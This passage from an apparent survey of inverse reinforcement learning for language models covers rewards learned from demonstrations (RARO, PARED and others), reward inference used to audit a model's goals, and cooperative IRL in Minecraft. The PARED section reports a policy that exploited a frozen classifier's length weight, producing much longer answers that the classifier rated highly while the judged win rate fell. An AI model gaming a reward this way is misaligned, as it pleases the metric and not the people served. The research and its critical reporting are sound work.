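They also checked whether the learned rewards measured quality, using a version of the method that included some fresh samples. For summaries, the rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of overlap with a reference summary. For mathematics, the correlation with correct answers was only 0.17. A solution that looks like the expert's can still end with the wrong number, so this reward would be a poor substitute for a verifiable reward.

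### Classifiers that recognise the author

A classifier that separates an expert's answers from a model's can succeed by relying on irrelevant features. Sun and van der Schaar used GPT-4 to write demonstrations for two much smaller models. A classifier could learn to detect the verbs GPT-4 tends to use or its formatting, and a policy trained with that classifier as its reward would copy the style without becoming more helpful.

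They therefore trained the classifier on answers from two versions of the same small model, using those from after SFT as good examples and those from before it as bad ones. Since the two versions behave similarly, their answers should differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues had used a similar idea when they ranked a robot's attempts by how long it had been learning. Neither method needs human rankings, but both assume that the later version is better.

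Sun and van der Schaar did not train a policy on this reward. They generated several answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-4 then judged the results:

| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | SFT alone | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Avoiding harm | Reward model trained on preferences | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | SFT alone | 93% | 4% | 3% |
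| Helpfulness | Reward model trained on preferences | 32% | 30% | 38% |

A reward learned without comparisons did about as well as one trained on them. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so the test partly measured how well the reward picked out answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns the reward and the policy together. It looks for the reward whose best policy, after a penalty for drifting from the starting model, makes the demonstrations most probable. Training alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and adjusting the reward to score demonstrations above the policy's answers. The reward adjustment uses the same gradient that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, but the reward is a large network instead of 22 weights.

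With unlimited data and a reward that could take any form, this would produce the same policy as SFT, so any advantage must come from the limits of real training. Zeng and colleagues point to two possible sources when they discuss why RLHF improves on SFT: a reward model may generalise to answers outside the demonstrations, and the policy learns from text it wrote itself. With ChatGPT as the judge, their models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters won more comparisons than models trained with SFT.

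In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, by Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), the language model writes its own demonstrations, which are safe refusals for seven categories of harmful request. IRL then fits a separate reward model to each category. This takes very little human time, but the reward models can't contain more information about human values than the language model and its instructions already did.

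### Learning to reason without an answer key

SFT has a weakness when a model should think before it answers, because datasets of questions and expert answers usually leave out the reasoning behind the answers. To make an expert's answer more probable, SFT would have to add up its probability over every line of reasoning that could have produced it, and there are far too many. Reinforcement learning avoids this sum because the model can try one line of reasoning and get a reward for the answer it reaches.

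*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses IRL to supply that reward. Its method, RARO, trains one language model to play two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reasons about the policy's answer and an expert's answer, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get a partial reward for a tie, which keeps training stable when the two answers are equally good.

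The team tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, on general mathematics problems, and on poetry. For the first two they could also train a model with verifiable rewards:

| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Poems judged better than the expert's, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
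| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifiable rewards | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

In Countdown, unlike the model trained with SFT, this model learned to propose combinations, check them and go back when they failed. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when the team allowed it twice as much reasoning as in training. After training, the team also used the critic to choose between 16 attempts at each mathematics problem in a knockout tournament, which raised the smallest model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

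RARO turns demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that the expert's answer is better than the model's, and it uses a critic instead of a labeller. Having the expert's answer helps the critic most when a question has one correct answer, because the critic can check whether the two answers agree. So although the mathematics experiment uses no verifier, the expert's answers partly serve as one. Poetry is a stronger test of the method's purpose, but the only evidence there is GPT-5's judgement, and GPT-5 still chose the expert's poem three times out of four.

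The method also depends heavily on two of its components. On mathematics, the smallest model scored 35.7% after SFT and 41.3% with RARO. RARO's score fell to 35.4% without the store of old answers that keeps the critic from forgetting what it learned earlier, and to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, so removing either one eliminated all or nearly all of the gain.

Unlike training with verifiable rewards, the game does not reward the policy for surpassing the expert. The critic is rewarded for picking the expert's poem, and a poem that is clearly better than the expert's is easy to recognise as someone else's.

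### A reward with eight named features

Most of these rewards are large neural networks that people can't interpret. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to the classical form, a reward built from a few features that people chose. Its method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the length, and five measures of topic. Another language model supplies the two scores.

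A simple classifier then learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers using only these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. The reward for an answer is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The policy trains to raise this reward, with the usual penalty for drifting, while the program keeps refitting the classifier to the policy's latest answers.

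The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own classifier, so the same feature could count differently for each, while a single policy learned to serve both. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The table also includes a smaller set of 500 demonstrations and a second model, Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters:

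| Training | Qwen, 4,000 | Qwen, 500 | Gemma, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – | – |
| SFT, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | – | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% |

The gain from 79.0% to 85.8% is the best evidence for the method, because both stages used the same demonstrations, so the model had not learned all it could from them during SFT. The advantage over DPO is less certain, since the 95% intervals overlap (78.9% to 84.7% for DPO and 83.0% to 88.2% for PARED).

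On Gemma, training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did much better than learning from the demonstrations how to weigh them. Learning the weights did better on Qwen, and the experiments don't show why the results differed.

The named features helped the researchers find a fault in one run, where they fitted the classifier once and then froze it. The classifier had given length positive weights, +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, so longer answers tended to score higher. The policy exploited this, and its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the policy's answers above real demonstrations about 92% of the time, but the win rate was only 58.1%. When they kept refitting the classifier, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

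Leaving length out of the features also worked, giving a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with a refitted one. Even with no SFT beforehand, PARED reached 84.6% without length, compared with 72.1% when length was included. The choice of features therefore affected the result as much as the learning method did.

A classifier that recognises demonstrations well can still measure quality poorly. In a separate test with another model, the classifiers scored a demonstration above the model's answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the answer they scored highest out of 16 from that model beat a random alternative only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

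Despite the paper's title, no humans wrote the demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote them for the main experiment, so PARED showed that a small model can learn more from a large one. Human experts would be less consistent and would make systematic mistakes, which the method has no way to separate from what the experts want. A single model judged all the answers and may favour certain styles. The intervals also don't include the variation between training runs.

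PARED's demonstrations might be more useful alongside other rewards than on their own. Wiliński and colleagues describe work by Damani and colleagues (2026), who combine a similar classifier with verifiable rewards. The verifier checks whether the answer is correct, and the classifier keeps the answer similar to the demonstrations in other ways. This also makes it harder for the policy to exploit the verifier.

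### Inferring what a model was trained to do

IRL can also use a trained language model as its demonstrator. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) inferred reward models from language models trained with RLHF. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the Joselowitz group's reward model turns the language model's internal activity into a score, and the group tested the recovered rewards by fine-tuning other policies with them. Developers don't always publish their rewards, so an outside auditor might use such a method to look for goals a model picked up in training.

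Several of the old obstacles to inverse reinforcement learning are smaller when it is applied to a language model. The model can answer any prompt as often as a researcher likes, so researchers can easily collect demonstrations across a wide range of situations. Anyone who has the model's weights can also calculate the exact probability of each answer. If the reward used to train the model is available, researchers can compare it with the one they inferred, which they could never do with a person.

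IRL would hardly be necessary for a model that RLHF had trained perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues' formula gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, from the probabilities of the trained model and the model it started from. But real training stops short of the optimum, and the starting model may not be public.

The ambiguity remains, because two reward functions can fit every answer an auditor has seen but favor different answers to untried prompts, which are the ones the auditor cares about most. An inferred reward also describes what the model does, which can differ from what its developers rewarded. A habit left over from pretraining would look like a goal, just as the smoker's habit looked like a preference.

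### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell had seen mainly as a tool for analysis, has also returned at a larger scale. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw and colleagues, applied it to Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. An assistant helps a person build a structure without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person wants. It plans ahead using a search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which actions the person would find valuable.

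The assistant did better in this game than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human participants, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. Unlike a policy trained on a fixed reward model, it stays uncertain about the goal and updates its estimate as the person works, which is the behaviour Russell had hoped for.

The assistant still depends on a model of how people act. If someone places a block by mistake and the model doesn't allow for that kind of mistake, the assistant will help them build the wrong thing. The designers also had to define the possible goals in advance, which is feasible for block buildings but much harder for what people want in general.
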